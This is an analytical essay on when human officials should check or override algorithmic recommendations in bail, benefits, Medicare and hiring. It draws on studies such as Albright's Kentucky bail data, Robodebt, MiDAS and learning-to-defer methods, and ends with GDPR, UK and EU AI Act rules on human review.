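Officials also have their reputations to consider. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a personal penalty for errors a judge makes by going against the algorithm's advice can lower the judge's threshold for detention from 50% to 33%.

A recommendation can do harm even if it contains no information. Suppose an algorithm recommends detention at random, and a judge correctly estimates that 100 of the people affected each have a 40% risk of reoffending. Without the recommendation, the judge would release them all and make 40 errors. With the recommendation, the judge detains them all to avoid blame for releasing someone against advice who then reoffends, and makes 60 errors. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings every possible way of giving recommendations is worse than giving none. As the penalty for errors made against advice grows, officials depart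 from advice only when they are certain.

Officials are usually penalized only for being too lenient, because a release that ends in a violent crime may reach the newspapers, while a needless detention goes unnoticed. McLaughlin and Spiess describe the same asymmetry in medicine, where an unnecessary test may annoy an insurer but a missed diagnosis can lead to a malpractice suit. Fear of blame therefore mostly discourages officials from overriding cautious advice.

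It also gives officials less reason to check. A judge who would detain the defendant even after learning that the risk is only 40% gains nothing by making the phone call that would reveal this.

Albright's study of Kentucky is the best evidence that recommendations affect judges independently of the predictions behind them. After an arrest in Kentucky, a court officer used a checklist to score the defendant as low risk (0 to 5), moderate risk (6 to 13), or high risk (14 to 24), then telephoned a judge and described the case and the risk level. In June 2011, a new state law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. The checklist stayed the same, and high-risk defendants got no recommendation.

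Recommendations affected judges' decisions through more than the predictions they convey. Judges could already hear the risk level before the law, yet their decisions changed at once when it took effect. In about 131,000 bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013, the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants released without a money requirement rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants, from a starting point of about 31%.

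Albright also looked at defendants close to the cutoff. Before the law, defendants just below it were 6.1 points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it, partly because the judge heard "moderate" instead of "high". After the law, the gap grew by 7.6 points to 13.7, an increase of almost 50% relative to the 16% rate of lenient bail just above the cutoff. That estimate comes from the March 2024 version of the study, and Albright put the increase at 30–40% in the April 2025 version.

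The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may have ignored until then. Albright estimated that judges had already used the levels in about 81% of cases, based on the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides. Adjusting for this reduces the effect from 7.6 to 6.2 points. The estimates at the cutoff also rely on less than three months of decisions from before the law.

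Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame, because they could point to the legislature if a released defendant committed a violent crime. The results are consistent with this, but also with simpler explanations. Some judges may have taken the law as a statement of what the public wanted and followed it out of respect for the legislature. Having to give a reason for departing from the recommendation may also have discouraged judges from doing so, although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. To isolate the effect of blame, a study would have to vary how visible a judge's mistakes are while keeping the recommendation the same.

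The recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants, mostly because judges in counties with more Black defendants followed it less. More lenient bail also doesn't guarantee fewer people in jail. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that the Kentucky reform had little to no effect on incarceration.

Elections test the effect of public scrutiny more directly. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* finds that bail judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and that their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so there is little sign that the extra caution prompted by public attention improved the judges' decisions.

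One remedy is for the algorithm to return "don't know" in close cases. McLaughlin and Spiess show that if officials face no extra penalty in those cases, such an algorithm can always be designed so that officials using it do at least as well as either would alone. Officials can then use private evidence where it is most likely to change the decision. Where officials are afraid to override a particular recommendation, the agency should also have the algorithm give it less often. Both remedies assume that the public will not later treat the lack of a recommendation as a warning.

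### Experiments that change the reward for effort

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested whether people put in less effort when they have a better algorithm. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and pick out the candidates who were strong at mathematics. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so the right answers were known. The recruiters earned their normal hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy.

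Some recruiters worked without AI, and others received AI recommendations that they knew were 100%, 85% or 75% accurate. Each recruiter reviewed 12 practice applications with feedback, then 32 that counted. Recruiters with the 75% accurate AI spent more time on each application than those with the 85% accurate one, and followed its advice less often. They were also more accurate on a scale that gave extra credit for justified confidence. When only the choice of whom to interview was scored, the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

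Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from Dell'Acqua's results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the worse AI and 74.4% with the better one. They would have been right 85% of the time if they had simply followed the better AI, so their overrides lowered their accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Dell'Acqua concludes that an organisation may get better results from a worse algorithm, but the employer would have gained most by having recruiters follow the better one.

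The theory behind the experiment assumes that anyone who makes the effort finds the right answer. These recruiters were wrong more than a quarter of the time on their own, so extra effort could improve their decisions much less than the theory assumes. Collins also points out that the two systems were described differently in the instructions, such as one having performed "very well" and the other "well". This wording may have affected the recruiters as much as the accuracy figures did. The experiment is good evidence that people work less when they think their AI is better, but it gives employers little reason to buy a worse one.

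Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, changed the payment instead of the algorithm. Their starting point is that a person who finds a task tiring will sometimes accept advice that is less accurate than their own judgement. If $\lambda$ is the cost of effort, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one, a rational person accepts the AI's answer whenever

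$$P_{AI} \ge P_H - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma+\beta},$$

where $P_{AI}$ and $P_H$ are the chances that the AI and the person are right. Suppose a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and the effort is worth 1 penny. Someone who would be right 80% of the time will then accept any advice that is at least 63% accurate.

To counter this, the researchers offered a bonus for solving a task correctly without the AI. They gave 180 people five minutes to identify objects in up to 30 distorted photographs, with an AI's suggestion and a rough indication of its confidence. A static bonus applied to every photograph, while a dynamic bonus applied only where the AI was unsure. Maximum earnings were £1.80 in all three groups.

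| | No bonus | Static bonus | Dynamic bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a right answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Bonus for solving it oneself | None | 3p | 6p, where the AI was unsure |
| Accepted the AI's suggestion | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve it, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Right answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

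Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance on the AI, but the static one slightly lowered accuracy. Many people in that group chose to solve a task themselves and then entered the answer the AI had given them. Some of these matches were honest, because the person and the AI had both recognised the object, but participants also wrote that they entered the AI's answer this way to collect the bonus. An agency that paid officials for every review marked "independent" could expect the same behaviour.

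The dynamic bonus worked better on the photographs it was meant for, those that people tend to identify better than the AI. Accuracy on these rose from 49.9% to 57.3%. The overall gain of one percentage point is too small to rely on with 60 people in each group. People with the dynamic bonus also worked more slowly, so they gave roughly 15.4 right answers in five minutes, compared with 16.3 without a bonus. An office with a long backlog might reasonably decide that the added accuracy doesn't justify the slower work.

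### When the agency gains from errors

In Huang and colleagues' model, the institution always wants more correct decisions than the worker does, but real agencies may not. If an agency saves money on wrongful refusals, it pays for both the official's time and the benefits when an official catches one.

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. The software compared claims with employers' records, sent questionnaires to people whose records didn't match, and could find them guilty of fraud without an official reading the file. People found guilty could have to repay the benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount. The penalties went into a state fund that helped pay for running the agency, so the state could gain money from a false accusation but only lose it by missing a fraud.

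The state later reviewed the fraud findings made up to August 2015. Of the 40,195 that the software had made alone, 85% were wrong. Of another 22,589 in which a person had some part, 44% were wrong. The second group may have contained stronger cases, so the difference doesn't measure how much people helped. But people can't have been verifying much if nearly half of the findings they took part in were wrong.

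Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings. The software took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work, and properly claimed benefits for the other six, appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight while on benefits. Officials had previously investigated such mismatches, often by asking employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips several years old.

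The government had counted the expected recoveries as savings in its budget, so a missed overpayment reduced those savings, while a false debt added to them unless the recipient successfully contested it. In 2021 the Federal Court of Australia, approving a settlement, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission reported in 2023 that tribunal members had repeatedly rejected the averaging method in individual cases. Because the department did not appeal and these decisions were not published, it could keep using the method despite the rulings against it.

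Medicare, the American health programme mainly for people over 65, now requires human review in a scheme with a similar financial risk. The scheme, called WISeR, began in six states in January 2026. Private contractors use AI and other software to review requests for certain treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis. They earn a share of the spending their reviews prevent. According to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs the programme, only a licensed clinician may decide that a request fails Medicare's coverage rules.

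Human review therefore covers the decisions that can wrongly deny care, as it should. But the clinician works for a company that loses income when a refusal is reversed. If the company's share of the savings were 15%, a clinician who overturned a wrongful refusal of a $10,000 treatment would cost it $1,500, plus the time spent on the file. Medicare tries to offset this by adjusting payments for quality and letting doctors resubmit a refused request as often as they like. How well this works depends on whether the adjustments outweigh the company's income from refusals, and on how many doctors give up after a first refusal.

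In the food stamp program, officially the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), states face penalties for different errors. The federal government funds the benefits and the states decide who gets them. Federal reviewers calculate each state's payment error rate from a sample of households that receive benefits, adding overpayments and underpayments together. Under Public Law 119-21, passed in July 2025, states with error rates of 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of benefits starting in fiscal year 2028. Their share will be 5% for error rates from 6% to just under 8%, 10% for rates from 8% to just under 10%, and 15% for rates of 10% or more. The national rate for 2024 was 10.9%.

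A state that distributes $1 billion a year would pay $50 million more if its error rate rose from 9.9% to 10.1%. This gives states a strong reason to buy AI that catches payment errors before federal reviewers do. Such software could help underpaid households as well as taxpayers, because the rate counts both underpayments and overpayments.

But the rate leaves out eligible households that the state refuses, because the sample includes only households that receive benefits. The federal government measures wrongful refusals separately, and they don't affect a state's share of the cost. A caseworker who is unsure about a family's income can therefore protect the state by refusing the claim or asking for more documents. Federal law requires states to use public employees hired on merit to certify households, but those employees work for the state that would pay for an overpayment, so the requirement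 doesn't protect applicants from that pressure.

### Making it worthwhile to check

Audits increase the expected penalty for an official's errors. Under Huang and colleagues' formula, a worker with an ability of 0.5 who uses an AI that is 95% accurate starts to check only if that penalty rises by 16, or twice what a correct decision is worth to the worker. If auditors examined one case in ten, the penalty for each error they found would have to be 160, or 20 times that value. Few agencies could or should punish honest mistakes that severely, so occasional audits alone are unlikely to restore checking.

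Auditors can also make matters worse if they examine only overrides, because this creates the penalty that McLaughlin and Spiess describe, and officials learn to follow the algorithm. Auditors should also examine cases where officials accepted the algorithm's recommendation. They should judge each file before they learn the outcome, since McLaughlin and Spiess note that a bad outcome can bias an evaluator's view of a decision that was sensible at the time.

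An agency can instead reward checking directly, for instance by giving officials credit for the time they spend on it. In the same example, the reward would have to exceed 60% of the cost of the worker's effort. But agencies can usually observe only signs of effort, such as how many documents an official opened, and officials can produce those without thinking about the case. The static bonus shows how quickly people learn to do this.

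Appeals use information that officials lack, because the person affected often knows exactly what is wrong. But they don't reveal benefits granted by mistake, because nobody appeals those. Many people with good grounds never appeal, perhaps because they are ill or don't understand the decision letter. Appeals give officials a reason to check only if the results reach them, and improve the system only if the agency must also correct similar cases, neither of which was true of Robodebt.

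When errors are rare, an agency can give officials more reason to check by seeding test cases. It inserts files with deliberately wrong recommendations into an official's ordinary work, records whether the official notices, and withdraws the files before anyone acts on them. Airports similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. In Huang and colleagues' example, a worker with an ability of 0.5 checks only if more than 12.5% of recommendations are wrong. With an AI that is 95% accurate, the agency would have to plant about 8 files in every 100 to reach that level, assuming it rewards officials as much for catching a planted error as for catching a real one.

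Planted files take up staff time, and they work only if officials can't tell them from real ones. They may also make officials so suspicious that they override correct recommendations, so the agency should also plant files that look doubtful but have the right recommendation, and count how often officials override them. Planted files are still probably the most useful of these remedies, because the agency knows the right answer immediately. In bail decisions it might otherwise never know, because it can't observe what detained defendants would have done if released (the selective labels problem).

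Officials also need enough time to check. An examiner who must finish 40 claims in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each, and can't routinely spend 20 minutes comparing payslips. Huang and colleagues find that under a time limit, some workers who would have decided by hand instead accept the AI's output unchecked. But a lower caseload helps only officials who have a reason to spend the extra time checking. The worker with an ability of 0.5 doesn't check a 95% accurate AI even with no time limit.

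None of these remedies will last if the agency profits from the errors its officials are supposed to catch. Congress could include wrongful refusals in the food-stamp error rate that determines what states pay. When an independent reviewer finds a wrongful refusal by a WISeR contractor, Medicare could charge the contractor more than it earned from that refusal. If the reviewer examined one refusal in 20, the charge would have to exceed 20 times the contractor's gain, unless Medicare used the sample to estimate the total number of wrongful refusals and charged for them all.

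## Giving discretion to the cases and officials where it helps

An agency can let officials override the algorithm in some cases without letting them do so in all. It can limit discretion to officials with a good record, to cases that people decide better than the algorithm does, or to a fixed number of overrides a year. Each arrangement requires different information and fails in different ways.

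### Officials with a good record

The simplest rule lets officials override freely once enough of their past overrides have turned out right, and requires everyone else to follow the recommendation. In the mid-Atlantic city, where about 10% of bail judges did better than the algorithm, such a rule could in principle preserve those judges' improvements and prevent most of the harm from the other judges' overrides.

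Building a record of an official's overrides takes years. Suppose both kinds of error are equally bad, so that overrides help when more than half of them are right. An agency then needs about 150 overrides with known outcomes to have an 80% chance of recognising an official who is right 60% of the time and no more than a 5% chance of passing one who is right only half the time. The city's 62 judges averaged about 610 cases each in three and a half years and overrode 18% of recommendations, or about 110 per judge. Slightly more than half of those overrides were detentions, whose outcomes nobody sees, so each judge had about 50 usable overrides.

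With so few overrides, an official's record depends more on luck than on skill. Suppose 10 of 100 officials are right in 60% of their overrides and the other 90 are right in half of theirs. If the agency gives discretion to anyone who was right in at least 30 of 50 overrides, about six of the skilled officials will pass, along with nine of the others. If it requires at least 115 out of 200, about eight skilled officials and two of the others will pass. But a judge in that city would need about 14 years to make 200 overrides with visible outcomes, and the tool would have changed several times by then.

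Once the agency restricts some officials, it stops learning from their overrides unless it asks them to write down what they would have done. If the algorithm recommends release and a restricted judge notes that they would have detained the person, the person still goes free, so the court can see whether the judge's fear was justified. It couldn't see this if the judge had been free to override. When the algorithm recommends detention and the judge would have released the person, the court can't learn from the notes whether the judge was right, because the person stays detained.

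Another objection is that giving discretion to only some officials treats similar people unequally. Two defendants may have the same score and the same confirmed place in a treatment programme, but only one appears before a judge who is allowed to take the programme into account. Giving all judges the same authority wouldn't produce equal treatment either, since they use it so differently, but the second defendant still has a distinctive complaint, because the judge may agree that the recommendation is wrong and be forbidden to act on it. The agency can meet much of this complaint by letting restricted officials refer a case to a colleague who is allowed to override the recommendation. Referral causes some delay, and it helps only if the restricted official notices the evidence.

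### Cases that people decide better

An agency can instead let the algorithm decide some cases and send the rest to people, for example those where the algorithm is least certain. In the fact-checking experiment described earlier, dividing cases in a similar way gave better results than having people decide every case with the AI's help. But a case that is hard for the algorithm may be just as hard for a person.

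Learning to defer is a family of methods that takes account of both. For a case with recorded data $x$, the system either makes its own prediction $c(x)$ or passes the case to a person, who decides $h$. In the basic version, developers look for the predictions and the hand-over rule $r$ that together minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-r(x))\,\ell(y,c(x)) + r(x)\,(\ell(y,h)+k)\big].$$

Here $y$ is the right answer, $\ell$ is the loss from a wrong one, and $k$ is the cost of the person's time. The rule $r(x)$ is 1 if the person decides and 0 if the algorithm does. Under the best rule, the person decides a case when their expected loss plus $k$ is lower than the algorithm's expected loss.

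An invented benefits office with 1,000 claims shows how this differs from going by uncertainty:

| Kind of claim | Number | Algorithm's error rate | Officials' error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wages | 700 | 5% | 15% |
| Self-employed | 200 | 30% | 20% |
| Conflicting records | 100 | 40% | 45% |

The algorithm alone makes 135 errors. If the office sends officials the 100 claims where the algorithm's confidence is lowest, which are those with conflicting records, errors rise to 140. If it sends them the claims from self-employed people instead, errors fall to 115.

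The main weakness is that the hand-over rule depends only on recorded data. It can account for officials doing well with self-employed claimants in general, but it can't pass a case to an official because of a fact that nobody has recorded, like Meehl's broken leg. An agency that divides cases this way should therefore let officials and claimants pull a case out of the automatic stream.

The method also requires past cases with both a known right answer and a person's decision, and bail records often don't contain both. It measures people on their old caseload, but officials who see only difficult claims all day may become slower or more suspicious, and the division of cases that was best last year may then be wrong.

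Sometimes an official must make every decision. Developers can still choose when the algorithm gives advice, a problem that Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, call learning to advise. Their objective adds up the errors that remain after the official has accepted or rejected the advice, and the time officials spend on advice that contradicts their first view. In a yes-or-no decision, contradictory advice that is right with probability $q$ removes an error if it is right and adds one if it is wrong. If the official accepts it with probability $a$, and considering it costs $\alpha$, it is worth giving when

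$$a(2q-1) > \alpha.$$

Suppose the advice is right in 70 of 100 disagreements and the official accepts half of it, without being able to tell good advice from bad. That removes 35 errors and adds 15, for a net reduction of 20. If each disagreement takes ten minutes to think through, the agency spends 50 minutes for each net error avoided.

Wolczynski and colleagues' algorithm also withholds advice that it predicts the official will probably reject. It bases this prediction partly on how confident officials are in their own decisions, because confident people reject more advice. On three real datasets and two artificial ones, it balanced errors and time better than comparable methods, but the people in these tests were simulated. A drawback in real offices is that officials who are confident and wrong get the least advice, and as Wolczynski and colleagues note, people's confidence seldom matches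 their accuracy.

### Rulings that break with the usual pattern

Algorithms can also help people choose which decisions to review. Laqueur and Copus (2020), in *Machines Finding Injustice*, propose letting a judge rule first, then using a model of the court's past rulings to select cases for review. The model estimates how often applicants win in similar cases. It leaves out factors that shouldn't affect the result, such as the judge and the time of day, so the estimate averages over strict and lenient judges.

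The "degree of error" is the gap between the estimate and the ruling, with a grant counted as 1 and a refusal as 0. If the model gives an asylum applicant a 95% chance, a refusal scores 0.95 and goes near the top of the review list, while a grant scores 0.05. If the chance is 50%, either ruling scores 0.5, so the list ranks surprising rulings above merely difficult ones.

This method avoids two problems that affect risk scores. Every case has a ruling, so there are no selective labels, and judges never receive a recommendation, so they can't anchor on one. The method also works for questions such as disability, where no later event like a rearrest shows who was right.

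Copus (2020), in *Statistical Precedent*, tested the idea on the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, where panels of three judges review the rulings of lower courts. Copus trained a model on 16,357 civil appeals decided between 1996 and 2010 and applied it to 1,890 from the next two years. The model had an AUC of about 0.70. Among published decisions, those with a higher degree of error drew more dissents, and later courts criticised or overturned them more often. When the degree of error was above 70%, a judge dissented in 29% of cases, compared with about 17% of published decisions overall. This result is encouraging because, although a dissent proves only that judges disagreed, the score is supposed to detect disagreement.

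Laqueur and Copus count a ruling as an error if most judges would consider it one. This definition misses mistakes that most judges share. If most officials on a disability board wrongly refused one class of claimant, for example, the review list would fill up with the few who applied the law correctly.

An unusual ruling may also rest on unusual evidence. Laqueur and Copus interpret a score of 0.95 as meaning that 95% of judges would disagree with the ruling, but this follows only if the model has all the relevant facts. Copus explains why in a technical note. Suppose the model predicts a 30% chance of reversal for each of 100 appeals. This could mean that 30% of panels would reverse each one, or that every panel would reverse the same 30 and none of the other 70, because of facts missing from the data. In the second situation, the 30 reversals all get a score of 0.7, though none is a mistake.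 Reviewers should therefore read the file before deciding whether a ruling with a high score is a mistake.

Copus hopes that panels will follow the court's collective view more closely if they know that other judges will see their outlying decisions. The same pressure could discourage a judge who has a good reason to depart from that view. An agency could limit this effect by not counting flags against anyone until a reviewer has found a mistake. It should also consider the stakes of each case. Copus points out that a large contract dispute with a score of 60% may deserve attention before a small one with a score of 70%.

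### Choosing benefit claims for review in Britain

IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* describes a trial that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is running in 2026. A machine-learning model helps choose which claims for Universal Credit, the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes, should go to the Targeted Case Review programme. A member of staff then examines each claim and decides whether to change or stop the payments. The department keeps some of the model's criteria secret so that fraudsters can't adapt to them.

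The programme had reviewed more than a million claims by the end of the 2024–25 financial year, according to DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025). Most people under review had done nothing wrong. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that reviewers found errors in 20% of the claims they checked that year, fewer than the department had expected.

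Better selection of claims for review could help claimants as well as taxpayers. If 20% of reviewed claims are incorrect, 1,000 reviews find 200 incorrect claims and burden 800 people whose claims are correct. If a model doubled that rate, 500 reviews would find the same 200 and burden only 300 people whose claims are correct.

The staff member's final decision protects claimants from losing money because of the model alone, but not from being reviewed. Critics quoted by IBTimes UK worry that intrusive reviews will cause stress for people whose claims turn out to be correct. If two groups make errors equally often and the model selects one of them twice as often, people with correct claims in that group are reviewed twice as often, even if staff decide every case perfectly. Reviewers will also find twice as many errors in that group. A later model that treated unreviewed claims as correct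 would wrongly rate the group as riskier.

This is a realistic concern. The department already uses another model to flag requests for advance payments of Universal Credit. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an internal assessment from February 2024 found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. A disparity in referrals doesn't alone prove that a model is unfair, because errors in claims may be more common in some groups. Only a random sample of claims can show whether they are.

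DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, reports that that older model was about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a random comparison group in 2024–25. The new trial could mix randomly chosen claims into reviewers' work without telling them which are which. Those claims would show how many errors the model misses and in which groups, and would keep reviewers from treating selection as evidence of guilt. The department has said it will consider alternatives if the model doesn't perform as expected, and the random claims would give it a standard for judging that.

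### A limited number of overrides

Agencies could also cap the number of overrides. A cap improves results if officials give up doubtful overrides that would mostly have been wrong.

Pokharel and colleagues work out how an official should spend such a budget. In each period one case arrives, and the official sees how much better the result would be with an override. This gain, $\Delta$, is zero when the recommendation is already best. With $\tau$ periods and $k$ overrides left, the official should override when $\Delta$ is positive and

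$$\Delta \ge V(\tau-1,k)-V(\tau-1,k-1),$$

where $V$ is the total value the official can expect from the remaining periods. The right-hand side is what an override is worth if the official saves it. It falls as the number of overrides left grows. In the last period it is zero, so any gain justifies an override.

The simplest interesting case has two periods and one override. An override saved for the second period will be worth the average gain, counting the times when the gain is zero. The official should therefore use it in the first period only if the gain is at least that average. Suppose the recommendation is best half the time, and compare two offices where an override gains 10 on average in the other half:

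| Gains when an override would help | Average gain, counting zeros | First-period rule | Chance of overriding in the first period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or 12, equally likely | 5 | Override for either | 50% |
| 2 nine times in ten, 82 one time in ten | 5 | Override only for 82 | 5% |

In the second office, an official who overrides at the first chance gains 7.5 on average over the two periods, while one who saves the override for a large gain gets 8.85. Waiting is better there because an official who uses the override for a small gain now can't use it for a very large one later. In the first office, the next case is unlikely to be much better than the current one, so the official has no reason to wait.

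Whether an official should use an override now or save it depends on how unequal the gains are. Multiplying all the gains by 100 would not change the decision, because the threshold would rise by the same factor. Pokharel and colleagues prove this for a broad class of distributions and for any number of periods and overrides. In one set of their two-period simulations, the chance of using the override in the first period falls from 32% to 20% as large gains become rarer and more extreme. They suggest that officials should be patient in intensive care, where a single override may prevent a disaster.

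A fixed budget of overrides can be unfair. A benefits examiner who has used all 20 overrides by November would have to refuse a December claimant even after finding that the payslips on file belong to someone else. The agency should exempt corrections of plain factual errors from the limit and let a supervisor approve extra overrides. Officials with overrides left at the end of the year may also use them on weak cases. This does no harm in the model, because the official knows the gain exactly. Real officials may see a gain where there is none, and a cap limits the number of these mistakes but doesn't make any single override better.

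The St. Louis homelessness records offer limited support for the model. Caseworkers there had no algorithm to override, and the researchers could observe neither a fixed budget nor how much each departure from the usual placement helped. The link between departures and vacancies described earlier fits a model in which departures have smaller downsides when places are free. But Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that it also fits the simpler idea that caseworkers respond to scarcity.

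Caseworkers also departed from the usual pattern more on Mondays, when the odds were 24% higher than from Tuesday to Friday. They did so more in October, when the federal fiscal year begins, than in November or December. The model predicts this early use of discretion when the gains are fairly equal, but the Monday increase could also occur because weekend staff leave difficult households until then. The records therefore show when caseworkers used their discretion, but not whether they were rationing it or whether households benefited.

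### How an agency can find out whether overrides help

None of these arrangements works unless the agency knows where overrides help. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, Engstrom and Ho (2020) propose prospective benchmarking, in which an agency that adopts a tool sets aside a random sample of cases for officials to decide without it. For example, the US Social Security Administration would switch off Insight, software that flags errors in draft disability decisions, for some cases at random and compare the results. Random selection matters because offices that volunteer for a new system may also have better managers. Engstrom and Ho make this criticism of an earlier comparison at the same agency, between branches that had chosen to group similar cases and branches that had refused.

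Benchmarking measures the effect of the tool, including any automation bias it causes. If the agency keeps benchmarking, it will also notice when a changing population makes the tool less accurate, and its officials will stay in practice. But benchmarking doesn't measure the value of overrides. Suppose officials make 180 errors in 1,000 cases without the tool and 130 with it. The tool helps, but if the agency would have made only 110 errors by following every recommendation, the overrides add 20 on balance. The agency can't learn this by comparing the first two figures. It needs a third random group in which it follows every recommendation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 13% and 11%, it would need about 4,100 cases in each group.

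Engstrom and Ho point out that officials who have worked with a tool may keep looking only for the errors it flags, even when it is off. They suggest including people who did the job for a long time before the tool arrived. Officials who fear for their jobs may also try unusually hard on the benchmark cases, which makes unaided work look better than it normally is.

A benchmark also requires some way of telling which decisions were right. In bail cases, a court can check whether the people it released reoffended. If judges release 100 people with an average calibrated risk score of 60% against the algorithm's advice, and only 40 reoffend, the judges probably knew something the algorithm didn't. The court can't check the people it detained against the algorithm's advice in this way, because they weren't released. A benefits agency has more freedom to test its refusals. It could pay a random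 few of the claims that an algorithm recommends paying but officials want to refuse, then investigate those claims fully.

For disability claims, where no later event shows whether the decision was right, the agency can use blind re-decision. A second official decides the case from the file, without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. The agency should include cases where the first official followed the algorithm, or the second will guess that every file is an override. If the second officials agree with the override in 65 of 100 cases, that is some evidence in favour of the overrides, though the second officials may share the first official's mistakes. The test is also biased against overrides based on something the first official heard and didn't write down. To interpret the result, the agency has to know how often two blind reviewers agree. If they agree in only 70% of these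 files, 65% is close to the highest rate of agreement that could be expected for any decision.

The reasons officials log for overrides are weak evidence on their own, but they become useful when the agency groups its other results by reason. It might find that blind reviewers support 80% of the overrides that cite a telephone call to an employer, but only 40% of those that cite the claimant's manner. It could then allow the first kind freely and require a supervisor's approval for the second.

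Sorting overrides by reason also eases the shortage of cases that makes individual officials hard to judge. The mid-Atlantic city had only about 50 usable overrides per judge, but about 3,100 across all 62 judges. Spread evenly over ten reasons, that would be about 310 per reason, about twice the 150 needed to tell a good reason from a useless one. Officials would soon learn which reasons are accepted, so the city would also have to ask for evidence, such as the employer's name and the time of the call.

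## What laws on human review require

An agency can't always decide how to divide cases between people and algorithms, because many laws require a person to take part. The weakest of these laws require only that someone be present. Others require that the reviewer have competence, time, access to the evidence, or authority to override the algorithm, or that the reviewer give reasons. Meeting only some of these requirements can still leave a reviewer ineffective. For instance, a benefits examiner who can override the algorithm but sees only a score won't find out that a payslip belongs to someone else.

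### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The article allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

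Because the rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, an organisation might try to avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment, makes this harder. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. The company outlined its methods but kept the factors and their weights secret, and said that its clients made the actual decisions. A German court found that banks almost always refused applicants whose scores were too low. The Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

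The Court wanted to close a gap in protection. If the Court had counted only the lender's action as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the lender could not have explained it because lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates it.

The judgment does not settle how much an official must contribute before a decision stops being automated. How often officials agree with the algorithm is a poor test. If the algorithm is right in 98% of cases, an examiner who studies every file and corrects every error will agree with it 98% of the time, almost as often as one who opens no files and would agree every time. A regulator would learn more by asking whether the examiner looked at the evidence and whether contrary evidence could have changed the decision. In guidelines finalised in 2018, European data protection authorities similarly called for reviewers who have the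 authority and competence to change the decision and who consider all the relevant data.

As of December 2026, Article 22 still applies in its original form, but the EU is negotiating a wider reform of the GDPR. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the European Commission's proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise draft in the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, appears to drop that change. The Council announced its position on the whole reform on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks on the final text can begin once the European Parliament also adopts a position (Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*).

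The UK already changed its version of the rule in February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act also lets organisations make many more decisions without a human, because they no longer need one of the old exceptions unless they use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. They must still tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A claimant may therefore reach a human only by asking for one after a refusal, so this safeguard, like appeals, doesn't help people who never ask.

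### Authority, competence and support

The EU's AI Act describes the reviewer in more detail. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include many that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits. In the European Commission's current text, *Article 14* requires suppliers to design these systems so that reviewers can understand their limits, interpret their output, and disregard or reverse it in any particular case. *Article 26* requires organisations that use the systems to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These organisations must also inform people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them.

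These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for uses such as decisions about benefits and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

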